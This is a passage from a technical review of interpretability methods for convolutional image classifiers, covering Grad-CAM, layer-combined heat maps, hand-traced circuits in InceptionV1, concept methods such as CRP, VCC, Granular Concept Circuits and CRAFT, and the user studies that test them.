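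The rotation experiment raises more doubt about whether the codes explain decisions. In 297 groups of pictures, Lyu and colleagues rotated a picture once without changing the network's answer and once far enough to change it. Both rotated versions had codes close to the original's and further from the code of a real picture of the new class. Cropped pictures gave similar results in 189 groups. The codes apparently reflect the picture's content more than the network's answer, so they would be a poor guide to when that answer will change.

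### The comparison with Grad-CAM

Lyu and colleagues drew Grad-CAM and pathway heat maps for 12 CIFAR pictures of horses and cats. Grad-CAM gave the same map for all 12, which they call "obviously wrong", while the pathway maps marked the right regions. They judged the maps by eye and didn't calculate a score.

They also used Grad-CAM at an unsuitable layer. For a CIFAR picture, the last convolutional layer's feature maps have at most two cells per side, too few for a useful heat map, so they took Grad-CAM from conv3_3, the seventh of 13 convolutional layers, where the maps are 8 by 8. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) had already found that Grad-CAM gives meaningful maps only at the last convolutional layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) confirmed across seven networks that it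 performs poorly except near the end of the network.

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the way Grad-CAM averages the gradients into a single weight per channel. Only the feature maps can then show where the evidence for a class lies. In the last layer, some maps respond to cats and others to dogs. Earlier maps often respond to both, in which case no choice of weights can separate the two animals.

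This doesn't fully account for 12 identical heat maps, because even early feature maps differ from picture to picture. Perhaps the weighted totals were negative everywhere, in which case Grad-CAM's final ReLU would have left 12 blank maps. Whatever the cause, the comparison shows only that Grad-CAM failed in the middle of this network. A fairer test would use larger pictures, or a method that keeps a separate gradient for every position.

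Looking right is also weak evidence for the pathway maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) examines methods that filter out negative terms on the way back from the class score. Their heat maps resemble the input image even when the network's weights are random and untrained. Adding 1 to the weights makes nearly all the negative ones positive, so pathway maps may have the same flaw. Lyu and colleagues don't report a randomisation test, which would be the obvious check.

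### One layer or several?

Early layers have fine detail but separate classes poorly, and late layers do the reverse, so combining their heat maps might give both advantages. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this with the pointing game, which checks, for each object class in a picture, whether the brightest point of the heat map falls on the object or within 15 pixels of it. They used the 4,952 test pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs that often contain several objects.

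They tried four ways of weighting the layers: equally, by depth, by how much the layer's responses vary between images, and by how accurately a simple classifier can identify the class from those responses. They then added or multiplied the weighted maps. The table shows the percentage of hits on difficult images, where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

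| Heat map | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, combined | VGG-16, best layer | VGG-16, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.3 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 |
| Gradient times activation | 81.9 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Plain gradient | 70.3 | 69.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 67.9 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 51.6 |

Gradient times activation works like Grad-CAM but without averaging the gradients. It multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient and adds up the products over the channels. This method benefited most from combining layers, although on all the pictures together the gains were only 1.0 and 0.5 points. For Grad-CAM, combining layers made little difference on ResNet-50 and lowered the score by more than six points on VGG-16, as one would expect if most of Grad-CAM's early maps are meaningless.

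Combining layers helped on both networks and both sets of pictures for only two of the nine methods Rebuffi and colleagues tested, although they write that it consistently improves several methods. They also chose each method's weighting for the table after seeing which scored best. With a plain average, gradient times activation did slightly worse on VGG-16 than its best single layer, but weighting the layers by classifier accuracy improved it in every comparison.

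The pointing game also can't detect a map that finds the object for the wrong reason. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.6% on the full set, which is higher than Grad-CAM's score for most of the earlier layers of ResNet-50.

Rao and colleagues designed a stricter test. They arranged four pictures in a grid and gave each its own classifier output, so only the top-left picture could influence the score they were explaining. The bottom-right picture showed the same class as the top-left one. Grad-CAM at the last layer highlighted both, even though the bottom-right picture could not have affected the score. Gradient times activation highlighted only the top-left picture.

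Rao and colleagues also point out that a heat map taken at a late layer explains only the layers after it and treats the earlier ones as fixed preprocessing. This is easier than explaining the whole network, which may be why Grad-CAM often looks better than methods that trace back to the pixels. When integrated gradients was also applied at the last layer, it located the right picture in the grid about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG-19, it did about as well even when traced back to the pixels, once its maps were heavily blurred, so much of the late layer's advantage seems to come from producing smoother maps.

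### Heat maps from hidden layers

A single map from a middle layer might be a better compromise than a combination. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) compares maps from many hidden layers with maps at the pixels and with Grad-CAM at the last layer, using two scores. The insertion score is the average class probability as pixels are restored to a blurred picture, most important first, so higher is better. The deletion score is the average as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better.

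On ResNet-50, the best hidden-layer maps scored 0.706 for insertion and 0.044 for deletion, compared with 0.684 and 0.147 for Grad-CAM. These hidden-layer maps came from DeepLift, which compares each unit's value with its value on a baseline image. Across four networks and both scores, the best hidden-layer map beat the pixel-level map in six of eight cases. But the best layer for insertion was not the best for deletion, and Herdt and colleagues chose both layers after seeing the results. The 0.706 insertion score also came from a slightly modified network.

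Herdt and colleagues modified the network to remove a checkerboard pattern from its gradients. Some convolutional layers move their filters two positions at a time, so neighbouring positions are multiplied by different weights and their gradients alternate. Replacing these layers with smoother ones trained to give the same output lowered accuracy only from 76.15% to 76.05%. The DeepLift maps became smoother, but across the ImageNet networks their deletion scores were about 12% worse. Herdt and colleagues suspect that the original network relies on some positions more than their neighbours. If so, part of the pattern correctly reflected how the network worked, and removing it made the maps easier to read but less accurate.

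Herdt and colleagues' most useful example is a network that outlines tumours in scans of stained tissue. The heat map at the pixels shows mostly edges and noise, and the last layer's map covers the whole tumour, which the network's output already shows. The map at an early hidden layer of the smoothed network marks individual cell nuclei, indicating which cells the network may be using. A pathologist could check whether those cells are plausible evidence, but the researchers didn't test this with anyone. Laying the map over the scan also assumes that each position in the hidden layer still represents the same spot in the scan.

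### Weighted combinations since 2025

Researchers still combine Grad-CAM maps from different layers, even though Grad-CAM is weak at early layers. In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) weight each layer by its average gradient and cap the largest weights at a level the user can adjust. A low cap gives early layers more influence. They tested the method on 928 photographs, each containing one class of object. For correctly classified photographs, the table shows the area where the map and the outlined object overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

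| Network | Last layer only | Plain average of all layers | *Winsor-CAM*, best cap for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 38.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 39.0 | 42.8 | 46.8 |
| Inception v3 | 37.4 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| VGG-16 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 38.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.8 | 28.0 | 39.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 31.4 | 30.8 | 35.0 |

The plain average did worse than the last layer alone on five of the six networks. Yet the paper reports as a key finding that the last layer has the lower overlap, which is true only for DenseNet-121.

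The results in the last column are too favourable because Wall and colleagues chose the cap for each picture by comparing the results with the correct outline. With one cap for all pictures, the best result on DenseNet-121 was 44.5%, which is 5.5 points above the last layer but only 1.7 above the plain average. DenseNet-121 was also the network on which combining layers worked best.

Wall and colleagues say that choosing the cap for each picture simulates an expert who adjusts the map. A real expert has no correct outline to compare the map with, and would probably adjust the cap until the map looked right. If the classifier recognised waterbirds by the water, the expert might adjust the cap until the map covered the bird. That would hide the classifier's reliance on water, which the map should have exposed.

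*Combi-CAM* (2026) adds up Grad-CAM maps from all 32 blocks of EfficientNet-B4, a network that estimates where a photograph was taken. The sum is meant to combine fine detail with high-level evidence. In Wall and colleagues' comparison, however, averaging the layers lowered the overlap most on EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network from the same family, by almost 12 points.

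## Circuits of visual features in convolutional networks

A path of numbered channels explains a decision only when someone knows what each channel detects and how one layer's detections produce the next layer's. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) worked this out by hand for parts of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They had spent thousands of hours studying its neurons, their term for whole channels. Later methods automate this work but usually check the results less thoroughly.

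### Reading the weights between features

Anyone who knows what the neurons in one layer detect can read from the weights what a neuron in the next layer detects. A small grid of weights connects each pair of channels, with one weight for each relative position. An active neuron in the earlier layer raises the later neuron's value if the weight at its position is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

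InceptionV1 has a neuron in a middle layer that detects cars. According to Olah and colleagues, it looks for windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. A made-up version with only two positions shows how the arrangement can be read from the weights:

| Position | Weight from window detector | Weight from wheel detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

A window above a wheel gives 1 + 1 = 2. A wheel above a window gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron also adds a constant before the ReLU. If that constant is 0, a window at the top is enough to activate the neuron. If it is −1, the neuron activates only when both parts are present. A gradient map of a normal car would be the same in both cases, but the weights and the constant together show whether one part is enough.

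Dog heads take a longer circuit, which spans four layers. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for heads facing left and heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. Later neurons respond to either direction. The network could have got by with a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, but the weights show that a neuron for "head with neck" accepts the head only on the correct side of the neck. A heat map would simply mark the head, whichever way the dog was facing. (There are also more direct routes to the later neurons, which skip the split into left and right.)

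If the right-facing neurons detect animals that face right, removing one should make the network worse at classifying those animals. Olah and colleagues had not yet tested their account of this circuit by editing the weights, and left that to a later article.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors

The most thorough case is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, where each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues first established this from the neurons' behaviour. Images generated to activate a curve neuron as strongly as possible contain curves, and so do the ImageNet photographs that activate it most. When they rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

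The researchers then examined the weights and found that most of a full curve detector's input comes from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. When an early curve detector and a full one have the same orientation, the positive weights in the 5 by 5 grid between them form a curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or zero. The full detector therefore responds, at each point along its curve, to a short piece that runs in the right direction. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative at those points.

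This reading is simplified because Olah and colleagues multiply together the weights of the two convolutions that the signal passes through in that part of InceptionV1, ignoring a ReLU. They also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation by using it to build curve detectors from scratch, choosing the weights by hand instead of training them. On synthetic curves, the artificial neurons responded approximately like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. They handled colours and textures less well, so the explanation captured the geometry but left out some of what training had added. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, which is manageable only because the neurons are nearly rotated copies of one another, so an explanation of one covers the rest.

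Rebuilding the curve detectors provides better evidence than most ablations. A wrong account of the weights would probably have produced neurons that didn't detect curves, whereas removing a neuron can lower a score even if the account of what it does is wrong. But a match on synthetic curves doesn't show that the rebuilt neurons would lead to the same labels on photographs, and curve detectors are many layers away from the class scores. Olah and colleagues concede that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's overall behaviour, but they hope that enough of these narrow statements will add up to an account of that behaviour.

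It is also uncertain whether the findings carry over to other networks. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but they describe their evidence as anecdotal.

### Neurons with several meanings

Interpreting a network's weights requires knowing what each neuron detects, but many neurons have no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that these share no subtle property, because images generated to activate the neuron show cat eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They call such neurons polysemantic and consider them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections.

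In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads information about cars over several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate neuron for cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and believe it lets the network store more features than it has neurons. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Two neurons are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose n1 responds to spaniels, n2 responds to terriers, and a car activates both. The next layer can separate the three:

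car = ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1)
spaniel = ReLU(n1 − n2)
terrier = ReLU(n2 − n1)

| Picture | n1 | n2 | Car | Spaniel | Terrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Terrier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spaniel and terrier in the same place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, with n1 removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who saw only dogs among the pictures that activate n1 most would label it "spaniel". But removing n1 makes the network classify a picture of a car as a terrier, which nobody would predict from that label.

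One remedy is to look for features that are combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few features from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. It also found curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones. Olah and colleagues had described the original family as covering all orientations, so even the account of the network's best-studied circuit was incomplete.

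### One heat map per concept

Tracing a whole network by hand would take far too long. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) automates drawing circuit diagrams, though a person still has to work out what the features mean. Its method prunes the network to preserve the response of one chosen feature instead of the class score. It removes whole grids of weights between channels, and the remaining grids form the diagram.

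Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, starts from the heat map instead. It shares out the class score backwards through the network as LRP does, but only lets through the part that passes through channels the user has selected:

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j if unit j is in a selected channel, otherwise 0

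R_j is the share of the score assigned to unit j, z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j, and z_j is the sum of these contributions over all i. Layers where the user has selected nothing follow ordinary LRP.

Suppose a bird's class score is 4, of which 3 passes through a channel for dots and 1 through a channel for red spots. The dot channel gets two thirds of its input from the wing and one third from the head, and the red-spot channel gets all of its from the head.

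| Heat map | Wing | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Dots only | 2 | 1 |
| Red spots only | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary LRP | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary map is the sum of the other two, so it can't show that the dots mattered three times as much as the red spots. Similarly, for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted mainly the head, with its black eye and red stripe. Splitting the map by channel showed that the most relevant feature was the dotted texture on the body.

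To show what a channel detects, CRP displays reference pictures in which the channel contributed most to a class score, rather than the usual choice of pictures that activate it most, because a channel can be active without counting in favour of the class. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels in a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons. On pictures of remote controls, the two channels for round buttons counted for the label "remote control" and the one for keyboard layouts counted against it. On laptops, this was almost exactly reversed. The fourth channel contributed little in either case but mattered for "typewriter keyboard". Someone who judged the channels by activity alone might have merged all four as duplicates.

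CRP can also trace a channel's relevance back to the channels that feed it. One VGG-16 channel appears to detect an animal on a branch. For a photograph of a bee eater, a colourful bird, this channel's relevance came partly from channels for horizontal wood and brown, knobby surfaces, and partly from channels for colourful feathers and threads. The result resembles the circuits that Olah and colleagues drew by hand, except that the strength of each link applies to one picture and follows from LRP's rule for distributing the score. Nobody removed the wood channel to test whether the branch channel's activation would drop. The channel names are also a subjective reading of the reference pictures, as the paper says of the woodpecker's channels.

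In the same paper, Achtibat and colleagues used an ablation to test how well CRP finds channels that matter to a classification. The heat map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark across the middle. CRP traced this highlight to channels whose reference pictures showed thin white strokes, mostly in written characters. The researchers set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence. The channels had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without them.

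They take this to confirm that the network works properly on safes without watermarks. One photograph is weak evidence for that, and other channels may have carried some of the same information, as backups do in other networks. The search in the opposite direction is more informative. One of the watermark channels also contributed to "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", and pictures of those classes turned out to have similar watermarks, some hard to see with the naked eye. But the same channel also helped to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so "watermark detector" would be an accurate name for it only on safes.

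### Concepts that span several channels

CRP treats each channel as one concept in most of its analyses, which polysemantic neurons contradict. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, avoid this by defining a concept as a pattern of values across all the channels of a layer. For a class such as "tow truck", their method builds one graph from many pictures:

1. In each layer, divide the pictures into regions in which the network's responses are similar. Start at the top layer and subdivide each region in the layer below.
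2. Cut out every region, set everything around it to zero, run it through the network up to that layer and average the responses over all positions. Group regions with similar averages. The centre of each group is a concept.
3. Estimate how strongly each concept contributes to each concept in a later layer.

For the third step, they train a simple classifier to distinguish the earlier concept's regions from random images. This gives a direction V in the earlier layer that points towards the concept. The link between the earlier concept and a later one with centre q depends on

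S = ∇‖f(x) − q‖ · V

where x is a region that belongs to the earlier concept, f(x) is the later layer's response to it, and the gradient is with respect to the earlier layer. The distance ‖f(x) − q‖ shrinks as the response approaches the later concept. A negative S therefore means that a small step towards "wheel" in one layer brings the network closer to, say, "wheel on the road" in the next.

In the VGG-16 graph for "tow truck", eighth-layer concepts for wheels and asphalt feed into a ninth-layer concept for a wheel on the road. In the last layer, one influential concept covers the truck and another covers its surroundings, including the road, trees, people and the car being towed. A developer could learn from this that the network relies on context across the whole class, which would take many heat maps to establish.

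The responses in step 2 may partly reflect the blank background, because a cut-out region on it looks unlike any training picture. Tests that delete pixels have a similar problem. The links are also calculated from gradients, which are accurate only for small changes. Kowal and colleagues checked the links by comparing the average strength of the paths to a class with the class score, and tested the concepts separately by suppressing one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers. A correlation between path strength and class score supports the links as a group but can't show that any particular link is real.

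Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, object that concepts defined this way don't correspond to specific parts of the network, which makes them hard to locate. They are right, but this difficulty comes with allowing for superposition. The method in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, by Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), links individual neurons instead. According to Kwon and colleagues, the user supplies a few pictures that share a concept, and the method scores the connections between adjacent layers by multiplying activations by gradients. It then refines these scores repeatedly and returns a single circuit for the shared concept.

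### Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon and colleagues also link individual neurons (channels in a convolutional network), but they look for many circuits in a single picture. They use two scores to decide whether a source neuron s in one layer connects to a target neuron t in the next.

The neuron sensitivity score measures how much the target depends on the source for this picture. They set the source to zero, record how far each neuron in the next layer drops, count any increase as zero and divide by the sum of all drops:

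drop_t = max(0, a_t − a_t without s)
S_NS = drop_t / Σ drop

The semantic flow score compares the pictures that activate the two neurons most across the dataset. It is the share of the source's top pictures that are also among the target's:

S_SF = (top pictures of both s and t) / (top pictures of s)

The following made-up numbers show how the scores work together, with ten top pictures per neuron:

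| Target | Normal value | Value without the source | S_NS | Shared top pictures | S_SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |

With thresholds of 0.2 for the first score and 0.1 for the second, the method connects only A to the source. B also depends on the source, but the method leaves it out because it responds to different pictures than the source does. C became more active when the source was removed, so the source had been inhibiting it, and the method does not count inhibition.

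The search runs forward through the network:

1. Find the root neurons, whose activation on this picture ranks in the top 1% compared with all other pictures.
2. From a root, compute both scores for every neuron in the next layer and connect those that exceed both thresholds.
3. Repeat from each newly connected neuron until there are no more connections. The result is one circuit.
4. Do the same for every other root.

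The threshold for S_NS comes from a statistical method for identifying unusually large values. Kwon and colleagues recommend applying this method above the 90th or 95th percentile. The threshold for S_SF is the average over the target layer.

Because the search doesn't start from a class score, it also finds concepts that have little to do with the label. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. It can also compare pictures of different classes, and it found a "wheel" circuit shared by tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

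Both scores leave out connections that were essential in the hand-traced circuits. Detectors for opposing curves inhibit each other, as do detectors for dog heads facing opposite ways, and a method that sets negative effects to zero can't represent this. The second score also favours neurons that respond to the same pictures. A wheel detector may respond most to close-ups of bicycles and a car detector to whole cars, so the score could miss a real connection from part to object. The averaged threshold makes this less likely, but the method is probably better at following one concept through the layers than at showing how several parts form an object.

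### The ablation results

To test whether the circuits matter, Kwon and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet pictures, set all the neurons in each picture's circuits to zero and recorded the average logit. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons at random, and the same number from outside the circuits.

| Network | Nothing removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside the circuits removed | Circuits removed |
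|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 16.12 | 6.41 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 14.58 | 6.18 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 19.93 | 12.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 15.88 | 12.95 |

In ResNet-50, removing the circuits lowered the logit by 10.76, about seven times as much as removing random neurons. The gap was much smaller in MobileNetV3, where removing the circuits lowered the logit by 4.39 and removing random neurons lowered it by 2.33. The average drop over the four networks was 8.61 for the circuits, 2.35 for random neurons and 1.60 for neurons outside the circuits (the paper gives 1.74 for the last figure, which doesn't match its own table). Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead of logits on three transformers. Removing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.57% to 39.72%, while random removal lowered it only to 72.76%.

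These results establish that the selected neurons matter for the network's output on those pictures. But random neurons are a weak baseline, because many of them are dead or nearly so, while the search begins with neurons that are unusually active on the picture. A comparison with equally active neurons, chosen without the two scores, would show how much the circuits add beyond high activity.

Another result in the paper suggests that the neurons connected to the roots may not add much. Kwon and colleagues loosened the connection threshold in ResNet-50, which lets more neurons into the circuits, and were surprised that the logit stayed broadly similar. They suspect that only a small part of the network is active for any given picture and the rest is redundant. Another possible explanation is that most of the damage came from removing the roots, which are in the circuits at any connection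 threshold.

The results also don't show that the circuits are sufficient. Kwon and colleagues define a faithful circuit as one that can perform the task independently. Testing that would require removing everything outside the circuit, but they removed only as many outside neurons as the circuits contained, so most of the network could still contribute.

They tested the connections separately, in the last block of ResNet-50. Removing connections in order of their sensitivity score lowered performance, and adding them in the same order raised it. The method by Rajaram and colleagues had slightly steeper curves, so its ranking may be a little better. The test covers only one block near the output, so connections between simple features in the early layers could still be wrong.

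Ablation also can't confirm that the neurons are labelled correctly. In the example with two dogs and a car, removing n1 destroys the network's ability to recognise the car, so a circuit for the car that included n1 under the name "spaniel" would pass the test with a large drop. Kwon and colleagues illustrate each neuron with four of its ten most activating pictures, which could easily miss a second meaning.

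Their analysis of an error comes closer to testing whether a circuit's name is accurate. ResNet-50 had labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. They set each of the picture's last-block circuits to zero or doubled its values. The score for "schipperke" rose most when they set the circuit whose pictures resembled soccer balls to zero, or doubled the one whose pictures resembled the dog. Both effects fit the names, although a single picture can't show whether the same edits would help with other dogs.

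The claim that one channel feeds another leads to more specific predictions. If a wheel channel feeds a car channel, then recording the wheel channel's activation on a photograph of a car and inserting it while the network processes a photograph without wheels should raise the car channel's activation. If the weights resemble those in InceptionV1, this should work at the bottom of the area the car channel covers and fail at the top. Removing all the neurons of a circuit at once can't distinguish between the effects at these two positions.

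## What people can do with features, concepts and circuits

A circuit diagram can describe a network correctly without helping the person reading it. Several experiments have compared people who saw only a heat map with people who also saw what concepts the network detected in the marked regions. Seeing the concepts helped people on some tasks and made them do worse on others. For whole circuits, the available evidence consists of people's ratings.

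### Finding a planted border

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* tests whether CRP helps people find a fault in a network. CRP splits a heat map by channel and shows reference pictures for each channel. Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet photographs, and one of them learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. The researchers then explained both networks' predictions for pictures with the border. Participants had to judge from each explanation whether the border had affected the prediction.

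The researchers randomly assigned 25 workers from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to each of five methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three methods. The other two, ordinary LRP and SHAP, scored between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference pictures | 89.1 | 72.6 |
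| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

If both cases were equally common, people would be right about 81% of the time with CRP, compared with 64% with Grad-CAM and 52% with integrated gradients. People were significantly more accurate with CRP than with each of the other methods (p < 0.0008).

People with CRP still blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases in which it had no effect (second column). If one classifier in ten relied on a border and a person with CRP judged each classifier from a single explanation, they would correctly flag 89 out of 1,000 classifiers and wrongly flag 247. Only about 27% of the flagged classifiers would be faulty, compared with 15% for Grad-CAM. Looking at several pictures per classifier should help, as long as people don't make the same mistake on each of them.

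The participants also knew which fault to look for. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, another concept method, TCAV, helped people only when the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' prior knowledge may have affected the results, and leave the question of whether people can find faults that nobody has described to them for later work.

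The statistics are also open to some doubt. According to the paper, the researchers chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. That is normal practice if they calculated the number in advance, but if they added people until the test gave a significant result, the p-values are too low. The margins of error, between two and four points, also fit a calculation that treats about 175 answers per cell as independent, although they came from only 25 people. The 17-point lead over Grad-CAM would probably survive a stricter analysis.

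It is less clear which part of CRP helped. The CRP group saw several heat maps and a set of reference pictures, while the other groups saw one heat map. If a channel's reference pictures all had black borders, the answer would be fairly obvious without any heat map. The study had no group that saw only the reference pictures or only the separate heat maps.

Participants' confidence and clarity ratings were poor guides to which explanation method worked best. People with integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did little better than guessing. They and the LRP group also gave the highest clarity ratings. People with CRP, the method that worked best, gave the lowest, so a developer who chose a method by asking users which was clearest would have rejected it.

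### Huskies, leaves and foxes again

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested concepts with the prediction task that Colin and colleagues designed for heat maps. As in the heat-map study, participants saw explanations only while studying, then made 21 predictions without them, in three rounds of seven.

CRAFT collects pictures that the network assigned to a class and cuts them into crops. It then looks for a few patterns across a layer's channels that together account for the network's responses. Each pattern is a concept, and the viewer sees the crops in which it is strongest. CRAFT ranks the concepts by varying their strength at random and measuring how much of the change in the output each one causes. It can also draw a heat map for each concept to show where it occurs in a picture.

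ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and an ordinary heat map did not explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts that CRAFT found looked like dirt and ski pants, and people clearing snow from a driveway often wear ski pants. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on how a person interprets the image crops. Fel and colleagues warn that concepts that are hard to label can lead to confirmation bias.

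For each set of pictures, the experiment had three new groups of 22 to 32 people. One saw CRAFT's concepts with their heat maps, another saw the concepts alone, and the third saw concepts from ACE, an older method that groups similar image segments. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

| Explanation seen while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
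|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Best saliency map for that set | 82.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 |
| ACE concepts | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT concepts alone | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT concepts with heat maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

On the wolf and husky images, people who saw the full version of CRAFT predicted almost all of the network's answers and scored 12 points higher than people who saw Grad-CAM, the best saliency map. This is the strongest result for internal detail in any of these prediction experiments. Most of the lead came from combining concepts with locations, since the concepts alone put people 2.3 points above Grad-CAM and adding the heat maps raised the score by another 9.7. The combination probably helped because the network told wolves from huskies by the background, so people could learn from the concepts what kind of background mattered and see from the heat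 maps that the animal didn't matter.

Fel and colleagues also count the leaf task as a success. CRAFT clearly helped compared with no explanation, but it beat the best saliency map by only 1.1 points. With about 30 people per group, each giving 21 answers, chance alone would often produce a two-point difference. The leaf results are therefore evidence that concepts can help, but they don't show that concepts help more than a saliency map.

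Colin and colleagues had suspected that heat maps failed on the foxes because they don't show what the network detected. Concepts do show this, yet all three concept groups did worse on the foxes than people who saw no explanation. People with ACE scored 12.9 points lower, and people with CRAFT did about as well as chance. One possible reason is that the two foxes share most of their concepts, such as fur and ears, so seeing these concepts doesn't tell anyone which fox the network will choose. Another is that the concepts led people to adopt a simple rule that the network doesn't follow. In either case, knowing what the network detects was not enough, so the earlier explanation for the failure of heat maps is at best incomplete.

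These comparisons have a weakness in common. The scores for people with saliency maps and for people with no explanation are identical to those that Colin and colleagues had already published, and Fel and colleagues list new participants only for the concept groups. They apparently reused the old results, so chance did not decide who saw a concept and who saw a heat map. Differences between the two sets of participants could account for a gap of a few points, though hardly for the 12 points on the huskies. (The paper also gives a total of 84 participants for the huskies, while its three groups add up to 76.)

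The comparison between the full version of CRAFT and the concepts alone doesn't have this problem, because both groups were new. The comparison between CRAFT and ACE doesn't have it either, and the gap there was 23.5 points on the huskies. Two methods meant to show a network's concepts can evidently differ more in usefulness than a good concept method and a good heat map do.

### Breaking a concept into parts

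Of the methods that researchers have tested with people, CRAFT comes closest to a circuit in that it can break a concept into sub-concepts from an earlier layer. It does this when a concept is hard to understand, using the 10% of image crops that contain the concept most strongly. For the class "parachute", this splits one unclear concept into several clearer ones.

Fel and colleagues tested the splitting with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. Participants saw five crops from the same class, four showing one concept and one showing another, and had to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

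| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, original concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Odd one out, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept as the better match for a crop | 76.1% | 75.0% |

People can evidently see what most of these groups of crops have in common, but they failed to find the odd one out in roughly a third of trials. Splitting improved results slightly, and the gain was significant only for non-experts (p = 0.043, against 0.18 for experts).

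The percentages in the last row are high, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Each crop belonged to both the original concept and the smaller group within it, and people chose the one that seemed to suit it better. A smaller group of similar pictures will usually look like a better match, even if someone formed it without using the network. Neither task tested whether people could predict what the network would do with a picture, or whether the sub-concepts in the earlier layer feed into the concept in the later one.

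### Reading a single unit

A person who can't tell what a circuit's units respond to will learn little from the connections between them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could do this for 767 units in nine networks. Participants saw pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Neither larger networks nor more training data made the units easier to interpret. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, whose circuits Olah and colleagues traced by hand.

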